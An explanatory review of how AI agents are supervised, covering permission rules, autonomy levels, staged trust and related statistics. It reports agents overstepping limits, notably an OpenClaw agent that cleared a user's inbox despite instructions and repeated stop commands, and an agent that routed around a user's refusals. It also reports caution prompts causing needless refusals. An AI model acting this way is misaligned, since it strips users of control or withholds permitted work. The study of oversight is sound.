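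All of these actions were irreversible. Zhao and colleagues would also allow an agent to act on an uncertain assumption if it tells the user while the action can still be undone. In their one test of this, they gave 13 of the earlier models a tool for restoring the record. Models that had held back now acted more often. Twelve models acted despite a reported second match, and 11 of them told the user about the doubt in no more than half of those runs. Being able to undo an action helps little if the user doesn't know that the agent may have cancelled the wrong flight. The test did not include the newest models, which may handle this better.

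Changing the tool can prevent the mistake without making the agent more cautious. In a simulated shop, Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and postcode. When the search returned the wrong customer first, 13 agents changed that person's account in about a quarter of conversations. Requiring the user's street address before the search returned an account eliminated these errors. Agents completed 66.5% of tasks with this search, about the same as the 66.0% they completed when only one customer matched. The simulated user always knew the right address and gave it truthfully, but real customers may not.

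### The case for informed abstention

*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) argues that agents proceed too readily because developers reward finished tasks. On many benchmarks, an agent that guesses a missing detail correctly scores as well as one that checked. An agent that stops to ask may run out of turns and get no credit.

One proposal, called informed abstention, has software block the agent's next step, name what is missing and offer a way to continue. If a user says "give Sarah a bonus", the agent should ask which Sarah, how much and why, instead of just saying that it needs more information. If it can't tell whether an earlier payment went through, it should check once and then hand the problem to a person. If it has all the details but no clear permission, it should state exactly what it is about to do and ask.

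The usual objection to such warnings is that agents already refuse too much. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian accept that needless refusal is a problem, and their experiment shows that a simple instruction can make it much worse. They tested seven models on 120 scenarios that called for a pause and 24 that didn't. Telling GPT-4o to be cautious raised the share of hazardous actions it stopped from 53.3% to 83.3%, but cut the number of safe tasks it completed from 19 of the 24 to one. The instruction had no such effect on some other models, including GPT-5.4-mini, which completed slightly more of the safe tasks.

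A check in the software worked better for GPT-4o. The check looked for missing details, confirmed the state of the system, and used a separate model to judge whether the user had given permission. It stopped 90.0% of hazardous actions and let the agent complete 91.7% of safe tasks. Across all seven models, it stopped 87.5% to 90.8% of hazardous actions and allowed 75% to 91.7% of safe tasks. The scenarios contained the same three kinds of problem that the check was built to detect, so it would probably do worse on the messier requests people make in practice.

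The difference in needless stops matters a great deal when most actions are harmless. Suppose each needless stop costs $25 in the earlier break-even example, where one action in a hundred is wrong. The written instruction would be worthwhile for GPT-4o only if a wrong action cost more than about $2,800. For the software check, the figure would be about $230, not counting the cost of running it. A stop often costs less than $25 because the user can answer and let the agent continue. But some models given the written instruction kept stopping for confirmation that the user had already given.

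## Letting users set how much the agent may do alone

Users can decide in advance how much an agent may do alone, either by choosing one autonomy level for a whole task or by writing standing rules for particular kinds of action. This lets them think about risks before they are tired or in a hurry. However, in an experiment with 113 people, most of the rules participants wrote only postponed the decision, and participants then approved most of the unrequested actions the agent proposed.

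### Five levels of autonomy

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to work without user involvement. They name five levels after the user's role and apply each to the same request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. The agent has the same model and tools at every level.

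| Level | User's role | How the agent handles the request | How the user keeps control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and leads the research. The agent suggests searches, summarises reports and completes code. | The agent acts only when the user asks or accepts a suggestion. |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, which the user edits. The agent reads reports while the user analyses data. | The user can edit the agent's work or take over at any time. |
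| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads the work but asks which topics to explore and whether its sources are reliable. | The user can pause the agent and request changes. |
| 4 | Approver | The agent chooses the sources and data. It stops when it needs a password and to confirm the report's format. | The user can list in advance which actions need approval. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report with its own data analysis and charts. | The user can read a log and switch the agent off. |

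At level 3, the agent might ask what the user wants from the report. At level 4, it picks a format and asks the user to confirm it, which is easier to do without thinking. Feng and colleagues list careless approval as an unsolved problem at level 4.

The levels don't measure ability, so a very capable agent can work at level 1, and a simple one can work at level 5 if its task is narrow enough. Feng and colleagues offer the levels as a way to describe designs and don't test whether any of them reduces mistakes.

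The levels also leave out how much damage the agent could do. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, add a separate scale for this, from agents that can only work with text they receive to agents that can make payments or submit final documents. They argue that an agent with more autonomy needs narrower powers, because people have fewer chances to correct it. An agent that scans new laws and posts summaries to an internal dashboard can run almost unsupervised, since it can't change official records. An agent that files contracts needs closer supervision, unless it can only save drafts for a person to submit.

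### How people cope when automation fails

The idea of choosing a level of automation is much older than AI agents. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) proposed a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. It separates gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. An email agent could therefore read and sort a whole inbox alone but leave the user to choose what to delete.

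Raising the level of automation may leave people less able to deal with its failures. This is the main finding of a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues later defended in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. ("DOA" stands for degree of automation, and the lumberjack effect is the idea that taller trees fall harder.) With more automation, performance improved while the system worked (average rank correlation 0.51) but got worse when it failed and people had to take over (−0.34). People also tended to be less aware of what was happening (−0.29). The pattern was stronger in the six experiments that compared systems that only analysed information with systems that also helped choose the action. If it holds for AI agents, a user who picks which emails to delete from an agent's list will be better prepared to correct a mistake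 than one who lets the agent pick.

In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that these results apply to complex professional work. Only four of the 18 experiments used participants other than students, and those four showed no consistent pattern. They then tested expert operators in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator and, in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), reported no trade-off. Wickens and colleagues replied that the study did not properly test the effect. The dispute may matter less for AI agents, because most of their users are probably more like briefly trained students than nuclear operators.

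A single autonomy level for the whole agent can also be too crude. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a US aviation report on several airlines that first gave their pilots a strict ranking of automation levels. They dropped it because pilots can switch on the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features in different combinations. An agent with access to email, files and payments has a similar problem, since a level that suits file searches would be too loose for payments.

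### Different settings for different actions

The 20 Virginia Tech students in the study by Pochampally and colleagues wanted much closer control over emailing a professor than over the other four tasks. For the email, their average trust in the agent was 3.10 out of 5, and their wish for it to ask first was 4.65. For the other tasks, average trust was between 3.80 and 3.95, and the wish to be asked first was between 2.40 and 2.85.

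One of those four tasks was checking which file to submit as a graded assignment. The stakes were higher than for the email, but the agent only identified the file, so the student could check it before submitting. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people care most about whether an action is irreversible and visible to others. But the two tasks differed in other ways, and students rated the email as the least successful result, which may have lowered their trust. Still, one student who had told the agent to send the email thought it should have stopped for a review first.

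Pochampally and colleagues propose settings such as "always ask before sending emails" and "never ask before searching files". They warn that people given too many options might choose the loosest or strictest settings instead of working through each option.

Software practitioners prefer similar limits. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 98.1% of the 107 who answered questions about permissions were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions. Clear limits on the agent's access made 81.3% more willing to grant it. Many would never grant access to sensitive data (61.7%), email or other personal information (58.9%), or administrator powers (56.1%). About half set limits before the agent starts, and 56.1% want finer controls.

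Limiting where an agent can work may not keep it to the task. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees gave an agent access to a whole workspace but asked it to change only one project, and it changed others as well. Another interviewee refused several of an agent's requests, but the agent continued by a different route, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether that route respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues want tools to distinguish "don't open my passwords file" from "don't do anything that needs my password".

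Ordinary users may find it easier to write rules about consequences than rules about files and tools. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, by Ting Yan, describes software that uses a language model to label what each tool can do, such as spend money or delete something. The user chooses "allow", "ask" or "never" for each consequence, and the strictest matching rule applies.

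The labels are not yet reliable enough for this to work as a firm barrier. In a simulation, a "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have covered and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced the misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%.

### An experiment with user-written rules

Yan also tested whether such rules protect people when the labels are correct. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, an airport trip and follow-up tasks. The agent proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were needed for the day's goals and seven were overreach, such as reading private messages or permanently deleting an old work timesheet.

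The first group approved or refused every action. For the second group, a language model reviewed the actions in advance, allowing eight and sending ten to the user. The third group wrote four rules before the day began, covering spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Five harmless actions were not covered by these rules and ran automatically.

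| | Approving every action | Automated review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time per person | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Overreach approved when the user saw a prompt | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

After statistical adjustment, the group with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved every action, with a 95% interval from 8.1 to 32.1 points. It blocked 14.5 points less than the group with automated review, but that difference was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. All three groups allowed most of the required actions.

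In this experiment, Yan's automated reviewer sent all seven overreaching actions to the user for a final decision, whereas Claude Code's auto mode blocks risky actions itself. The experiment therefore doesn't show how user-written rules compare with a classifier that blocks actions.

The rules saved about seven prompts per person compared with approving everything, but they did not reliably save time. The adjusted saving was 13 seconds, with an interval from 46 seconds saved to 21 seconds lost. Participants spent about 98 seconds answering prompts, which implies that writing the rules took about 31 seconds. Someone who kept the same rules for a second day would not have to write them again and might save around 44 seconds.

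### Why the rules protected people less

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Almost half of them chose "ask" for all four categories. Choosing "ask" let participants decide each case as it arose, but it meant they had settled very little in advance.

The 35 participants faced 245 overreaching actions in total. The "never" rules blocked 31 of these, and the "allow" rules let 15 run. The "ask" rules sent the remaining 199 to the user, who approved 133. Users therefore explicitly approved about 90% of the overreaching actions that went ahead.

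If these participants had approved overreach at the same rate as the group that saw every action, they would have blocked about 61% of it, close to that group's 59.6%. The weaker protection therefore came from how people answered the prompts.

Yan's experiment doesn't show why people with rules approved more. It may partly be that the most cautious people wrote "never" rules and so saw fewer prompts, leaving more permissive people to answer the rest. This can't account for the whole gap, because even if every action that a "never" rule blocked counts as a refusal, 60% of all overreach still went ahead, compared with 40% and 46% in the other groups. People with rules also showed no clear sign of haste, spending about nine seconds on each prompt, while people who approved everything spent about eight. Writing rules may have made participants feel they had already been careful, but Yan didn't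 test this.

The measure of overreach is also rather strict. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Nobody had asked for the call, but a user could reasonably think it was a good idea, and 88% of those asked to approve each action accepted it. This objection is weaker for the more intrusive actions. Among people who saw a prompt, those with rules let the agent read private messages 74% of the time, compared with 35% for those asked to approve each action. For deleting the timesheet, the figures were 59% and 35%.

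The participants had no real money or data at stake, and Yan recruited some members of the rules group after random assignment had ended. The gap was slightly larger among the first 94 participants, so the late recruits did not cause it. People in every group reported a high level of control, which suggests that feeling in control is a poor guide to how well a setting protects them.

### When "ask" is the right rule

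"Ask" looks like a safe compromise between "allow" and "never", but its value depends on how carefully the user reads the prompts. In the earlier break-even example, one action in a hundred is wrong, a prompt costs 50 cents, and users catch 14% of wrong actions. If blocking a good action loses $25 of value, the average cost of each rule is:

| Rule | Average cost per action, where a wrong action costs L dollars |
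|---|---|
| Allow | 0.01 × L |
| Ask | 0.0086 × L + 0.50 |
| Never | 24.75 |

"Allow" is the cheapest setting when a wrong action costs less than about $357, "ask" is cheapest from there to about $2,820, and "never" is cheapest above that. If users caught half of wrong actions, the range for "ask" would widen to between $100 and $4,850. "Ask" is therefore the best setting for fewer kinds of action when a user is tired than when they are attentive.

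A "never" rule is most useful for things the agent rarely needs to do. In Yan's experiment, both actions that involved private information were overreach, so forbidding such access would have prevented them without blocking any required action. Only ten of the 35 participants set this rule. They couldn't know what the agent would need, however, and "never" rules across all categories also blocked 11 required actions.

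Yan suggests showing users examples of what an "ask" rule would send back to them, with an estimate of how often. One-time exceptions could make a "never" rule less restrictive. After a user approves several messages to the same person, the software could also offer a rule that allows messages to that person only. But a tired user might accept the new rule as quickly as they approved the earlier messages.

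### How settings drift

Users can loosen an agent's permissions without ever deciding to give it much more freedom. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule by hand that allowed some shell commands without a prompt. About 5% of users allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed every command for a tool such as Python. A Python program can delete files or send data, so these rules are almost as broad as allowing every shell command. Nearly everyone who had written a rule had therefore given the agent close to unlimited freedom to run commands.

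The share with such a rule was growing by about one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions start in the mode that skips prompts, and 62% of users had at some point either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

Part of the reason may be that loosening a setting brings immediate relief, while the risk is easy to forget. If someone clicks "don't ask again" to finish a job quickly, the rule may still apply months later, on a project where mistakes would do much more harm. The figures don't show how many of these users regretted the change or were harmed by it. Some may run the agent in a sandbox, where broad permissions are much safer.

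The figures fit poorly with what practitioners say they want. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 22.4% said they refuse blanket permissions and prefer the agent to ask each time. 69.2% were less willing to let an agent delete files than to grant other permissions, yet a rule that allows every Python command lets the agent delete files without asking. The two samples differ, but some people may not realise how much such a rule allows.

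Broad permission rules could expire after a week or at the end of a project, and the software could show users which rules are active when they start a new task. One interviewee in Salerno and colleagues' study asked for a permanent place to see active permissions, and another wanted separate settings for each project.

### Defaults

The default sets how much an agent may do alone for users who never open the settings. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default in new sessions for users who had not chosen a mode. Those who had chosen another mode might see a one-time offer to switch, and defaults set by team administrators stayed in place.

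This approach respects users' earlier choices, but it may miss the people who would benefit most. Those who start sessions with prompts off probably chose to, and they get the automated check only if they accept the offer.

The new default also counters some of the drift, because auto mode ignores very broad rules. But those rules stay in the user's settings file and take effect again if the user leaves auto mode.

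An employer can set the default for all its staff, as the healthcare company Garner Health did for 550 employees. It can also add rules that the classifier must enforce even if an employee asks for an exception. Such rules suit actions that could harm the whole company, because one tired employee can't remove the protection with a click. But a rule written for everyone will sometimes block useful work, and the person who wrote it may never hear about it.

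### Returning only risky decisions to the user

An agent can work alone until software detects a risk, instead of asking about every action of a certain kind. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 450 people. An agent spoke for each participant in a text chat with two simulated colleagues or relatives. Participants supplied real personal information, including facts they didn't want the others to know.

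Some agents asked before sending each message, some never asked, and some asked only when a separate model detected sensitive information. The researchers also varied whether the agent could see all of the participant's information, only the non-sensitive parts, or none.

People whose agent asked only about risky messages rated their privacy concern 0.79 points lower on the survey scale, and their trust 0.49 points higher, than people whose agent always asked. People whose agent never asked did not differ significantly from those whose agent always asked. Giving an agent all of the participant's information raised privacy concern and lowered trust, but these effects were weaker when the agent asked about risky messages.

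Participants also felt more in control when the agent asked selectively than when they approved every message, although they had less control in practice. Zhang and colleagues suggest that constant requests can tire people, whereas a request at a risky moment feels like useful help. People also have less reason to switch off a setting they find tolerable.

The evidence that selective questions help people notice leaks is much weaker. Among participants whose agent had all their information, 68% of those whose agent asked selectively recognised that it had revealed something sensitive, compared with 62% of those whose agent always asked and 58% of those whose agent never asked. Each group had about 50 people, so the gap between asking selectively and always asking is about three people.

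The detector also missed about 16% of the messages that revealed sensitive information, although it raised only three false alarms in 2,250 messages. An agent that always asks gives its user a chance to catch a leak the detector missed, but one that asks selectively sends the message without asking. Greater trust could make this problem worse if people check the agent's messages less often because they expect it to ask whenever something is wrong.

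## Widening an agent's freedom as it proves reliable

A user who sets an agent's autonomy level on the first day has to guess how reliable the agent will be. Under staged trust, the agent starts with very little freedom and gets more as it builds a record of good results. This works well when mistakes are common and minor, because they will show up within a few weeks of use. It works much less well for rare, serious mistakes, since an agent can have a clean record for months and still be unsafe.

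### The procedure

*The Agentic Company OS* (2026), a design for businesses that rely on agents, has four levels of trust. At the first, the agent drafts actions but never carries them out. At the second, a person approves each draft. At the third, the agent acts alone and a person checks a sample of its work. At the fourth, people only audit the records afterwards. An agent has a separate level for each kind of task, so a sales agent can assess new customers freely while only drafting contract terms. Large refunds and legal commitments need approval however good the agent's record is, and the agent cannot edit its own level.

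The design leaves open how results should move a task from one level to the next. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes a rule based on the correction rate, the share of outputs in a batch that a person had to correct. The agent moves up only if its rate is within a set limit and lower than it was three batches earlier, and a person authorises the change. It moves down automatically if corrections become too frequent or the requests look too unfamiliar. An agent that has never needed a correction would never move up under this rule, because its rate cannot fall below zero. Using the limit alone would avoid this.

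For an agent that handles a company's expense claims, the whole procedure might look like this:

1. The agent only suggests whether to approve each claim, and a person decides.
2. The software records the outcomes separately for meals, travel and equipment, along with the version of the model.
3. After 300 meal claims without a mistake, a manager lets the agent approve small meal claims alone. Travel and equipment claims still go to a person.
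4. If the agent approves a bad claim, or the developer replaces the model, meal claims go back to a person.

### What a clean record proves

The figure of 300 comes from a short calculation. If an agent fails at a rate p and its runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one at which this chance is 5%:

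(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. After 60 clean runs it is 5%, and after 300 it is 1%.

The Beta-Bernoulli update uses the same record to estimate how likely each possible failure rate is. A designer who knows nothing about the agent can start with Beta(1, 1), a distribution that treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Each failure adds one to the first number and each clean run adds one to the second. After f failures and s clean runs:

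Beta(1, 1) becomes Beta(1 + f, 1 + s)

expected failure rate = (1 + f) ÷ (2 + f + s)

The two methods give similar limits when there are no failures:

| Clean runs | 3 ÷ n | Exact upper bound | Expected failure rate (Beta) | 95% limit (Beta) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 25.9% | 8.3% | 23.8% |
| 60 | 5% | 4.9% | 1.6% | 4.8% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.0% | 0.3% | 1.0% |

The Beta update also handles failures. If the agent fails on its 61st run, the expected failure rate doubles from 1.6% to 3.2%, and the limit rises from 4.8% to 7.4%.

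In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, Taneja and Weber (2026) criticise the common practice of trusting an agent after ten clean approvals, since ten approvals cannot rule out a failure rate as high as 25.9%. They calculate that meeting an operator's own stated risk tolerance would require 3 to 15 times as much evidence.

The number of clean runs an agent needs also depends on how the threshold is defined. *SAFEFLOW* (2025), a protocol for agent systems, promotes an agent when its expected success rate exceeds a figure such as 98%. With a Beta(1, 1) prior, 49 clean runs would be enough, but there would still be a 36% chance that the true success rate was below 98%. *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation* (2026) takes a stricter approach and calculates the probability that a controller is at least as reliable as required. With the same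 prior, requiring a 95% probability that the agent's true success rate is at least 98% would take 148 clean runs.

Even one or two failures make the test much longer. According to *CORE-RL* (2026), which covers systems trained by trial and error, showing with 90% confidence that the failure rate is below 5% takes 45 runs if none fail, 77 if one fails and 105 if two fail.

Restarting the count after each failure would let an unreliable agent pass eventually. An agent that fails 5% of the time has less than a 5% chance of getting its first 60 runs right, but with restarts it will reach 60 in a row after about 414 runs on average. The software should therefore keep old failures in the record unless someone has found and fixed the cause.

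### Why rare failures take too long to rule out

The more a mistake costs, the more evidence a user needs before dropping a check. In the earlier break-even example, a prompt costs 50 cents and catches 14% of wrong actions. Leaving out false blocks, it stops paying for itself once the failure rate falls below 0.50 ÷ (0.14 × L), where L is the loss from a wrong action. The 3/n rule then gives the number of clean runs needed to show that the rate is that low:

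| Loss from a wrong action | Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Time at ten runs a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| $357 | 1% | 300 | 1 month |
| $2,000 | 0.18% | 1,680 | 5.5 months |
| $50,000 | 0.007% | 42,000 | 11.5 years |

Few users will keep count for five months, and the developer will have replaced the model long before 11 years are up. For the most serious actions, it makes more sense to keep the check permanently or make the action reversible. Taneja and Weber, whose company develops software of this kind, permanently exclude 13 of their 33 classes of action from automatic approval. In a test with 53 sets of instructions that mentioned an excluded action, the agent attempted such an action in 23 cases, and the software stopped it every time.

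A good record on single steps is also weak evidence that an agent will be reliable on long tasks. An agent that has completed 60 steps without a mistake could still make mistakes on 5% of steps, and at that rate it would make at least one mistake in 64% of 20-step tasks.

All these calculations assume that someone notices every failure. Weber and Taneja warn that a low correction rate can mean that the reviewer has stopped checking carefully. Suppose an agent gets one action in ten wrong and the reviewer catches 14% of the mistakes. The chance that 60 actions will pass without a correction is then 43%, compared with 0.2% if the reviewer caught every mistake. Like Mitchell and colleagues, Weber and Taneja recommend planting occasional known errors.

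### Summer Yue's two inboxes

The biggest assumption in giving a reliable agent more freedom is that new tasks will resemble the old ones. Summer Yue's experience with OpenClaw in February 2026, mentioned earlier, shows what can happen when they don't.

*AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Yue had tried the agent on a test inbox for weeks. It worked well, and she came to trust it. She then pointed it at her real inbox and told it to "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to", according to the post that Willison reproduced. The real inbox was so large that the software had to compact the conversation, and Yue said the agent lost her instruction in the process.

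Her screenshots show the agent running commands to clear the inbox, including one to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of messages to keep. At 6:00 p.m. she asked what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it not to do that, then to stop, then to stop again in capitals. It carried on until she ran to her Mac mini and shut it down. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that readers later told her OpenClaw has a built-in stop command, the word "stop" by itself.

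Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox. In *Meta’s Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake*, Landymore quotes a message in which the agent reported trashing or archiving hundreds of emails. It is unclear how many emails Yue lost for good, since mail programs often keep trashed messages for a while.

Yue asked the agent only for suggestions and had not decided to give it more freedom, but it was able to delete mail, and nothing enforced her instruction. If the test inbox in her trial was too small to trigger compaction, even 3,000 clean runs on it would not have shown what happened after compaction. Yue later wrote that she "got overconfident".

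A designer could treat a large change in the amount of data, the tools or the stakes as a new kind of task, with its own track record. In Yue's case, the agent would have started on the real inbox with read-only access, able to make suggestions but not delete anything.

Deciding what counts as the same kind of task is difficult, however. Taneja and Weber's software classifies each command separately. Because no single command was dangerous, it failed to detect the danger in all three test cases where a series of commands downloaded a script, made it executable and then ran it. An agent could therefore earn the freedom to run commands that look harmless, then combine them to do something much riskier.

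### When to take freedom back

Most designs withdraw freedom faster than they grant it. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (Shihab, Felde and colleagues, 2026) simulates a rule that raises an agent's level after three good readings in a row but lowers it immediately if the agent's readiness score drops by more than 0.10 in one step. The score combines measures of trust, stability and risk. When performance collapsed suddenly, this rule reacted in the same step, while a rule that needed three readings to move the level either way took two steps longer.

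The faster rule did much worse when the decline was gradual. With the same decline spread over 5 to 20 steps, it left the agent with too much freedom for an average of 16 to 19 of the 20 steps in the period of decline, compared with about ten for the slower rule. The faster rule reacts only to sudden drops, so an agent can get steadily worse without losing any freedom. A designer could prevent this by also reducing the agent's freedom whenever its score stays below a fixed minimum.

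*Trust-Gated Capability Control* (2026) takes another approach, using a Beta update in which old results gradually lose weight and each failure counts more than a success. If a failure counts three times as much, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time ends up with a trust score of 0.75. Fading helps the score respond to change, but it limits how much a long record can prove. If each old result loses 2% of its weight with every new run, even an endless clean record counts as only 50 runs, which by the 3/n rule cannot rule out a failure rate of 6%.

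A change of model is a stronger reason to start again, because the record describes a system no longer in use. *Soei* (2026), a design for coding agents, reruns saved tests and automatically lowers the agent's level if the results get worse, for instance after an upgrade. This can be much quicker than waiting for new tasks, though it is hard to rerun a task that involves real payments or other people. A designer could also count part of the old record. If 300 clean runs on the old model count as 30 for the new one, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1% to about 9%.

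### What experienced users do

Most users loosen their supervision over time without following a formal procedure. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people used Claude Code before auto mode. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

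Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. The rise in interruptions is some evidence against complacency, since people who had stopped paying attention would presumably interrupt less. New users who review each action before it runs have less need to interrupt, because they can refuse a bad one.

But an interruption doesn't always mean the user caught a mistake. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions that Claude itself classified, 32% supplied missing information or corrections, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more input. Manual approval was also the default, so some people may simply have been changing a setting they never liked. And people who reach 750 sessions are unusually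 keen, while those who had bad experiences may have left.

Data from Anthropic's staff is slightly better evidence that more freedom can be justified. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. However, a better model could explain both changes even if users' judgement did not improve.

The data fit both learned judgement and growing complacency, and some users may well show both, getting better at noticing when an agent has misunderstood a task but worse at noticing a rare destructive command. Planting harmless fake mistakes in the agent's work for new and experienced users would help separate judgement from complacency. The timing of users' interventions would also matter, because interrupting is a poor defence against an agent that can delete a database in nine seconds.

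### Why human learners are a poor model

Staged freedom was used with people before it was used with AI agents. In *Training Wheels in a User Interface* (1984), Carroll and Carrithers gave beginners a version of a commercial word processor that blocked functions they often triggered by mistake. These beginners learned faster than those with the full version and did better on a later test of understanding. Those with the full version spent almost a quarter of their time recovering from errors that the training version prevented.

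Graduated driver licensing applies the same idea to new drivers. Learners drive first under supervision, then alone with restrictions such as limits on night driving and young passengers, and finally with a full licence. Evaluations have generally found fewer crashes among 16-year-olds after such schemes begin. Masten, Foss and Marshall (2011) compared fatal crash rates across US states from 1986 to 2007. The strongest schemes were associated with a 26% lower rate among 16-year-old drivers but a 12% higher rate among 18-year-olds, with no clear reduction for teenagers overall. The schemes were not randomly assigned, so other differences between states may have affected the results. The rise among 18-year-olds may be because some teenagers waited until 18 to get a licence, when many of the restrictions no longer applied, and so had less practice.

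These schemes protect learners while they improve. An agent's model usually stays the same between tasks, so a user can learn about the agent from 300 supervised runs, but the agent may not get any better. Drivers also keep their skills when they change cars, whereas an agent that switches to a new model can get better at most tasks and worse at one that the old model handled reliably.

Weber and Taneja's system learns from supervision by saving people's corrections and using them to guide later work. In a small demonstration, structured training material raised the average quality score from 0.717 to 0.957. However, another AI model did the scoring, and the demonstration did not test whether staging prevented harmful actions.

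### The cost of waiting

Staged trust delays much of the benefit of having an agent. At half a minute each, 300 approvals take two and a half hours, or $150 of the user's time in the break-even example. Doing this for ten kinds of task would cost $1,500, and the user could have to pay much of that again after a change of model. The work also has to wait for each approval.

Waiting for an agent to prove reliable wastes time if it was reliable from the start. Anthropic believes that current models can handle more autonomy than people give them, partly because the longest stretches of work in Claude Code are much shorter than the tasks models complete in tests, though it accepts that the two measures are not directly comparable. A long trial period may also backfire if users tire of approval prompts and switch them off.

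None of the studies described here compares staged with immediate autonomy for AI agents, so the size of the benefit is unknown. A trial could randomly assign users to start with suggestions only or with full access, using the same agent and a safe copy of their data. It would need to measure harmful actions, finished work and time spent supervising. Replacing the model halfway through would show whether users in the staged group tightened their supervision again or kept trusting a record that no longer applied.
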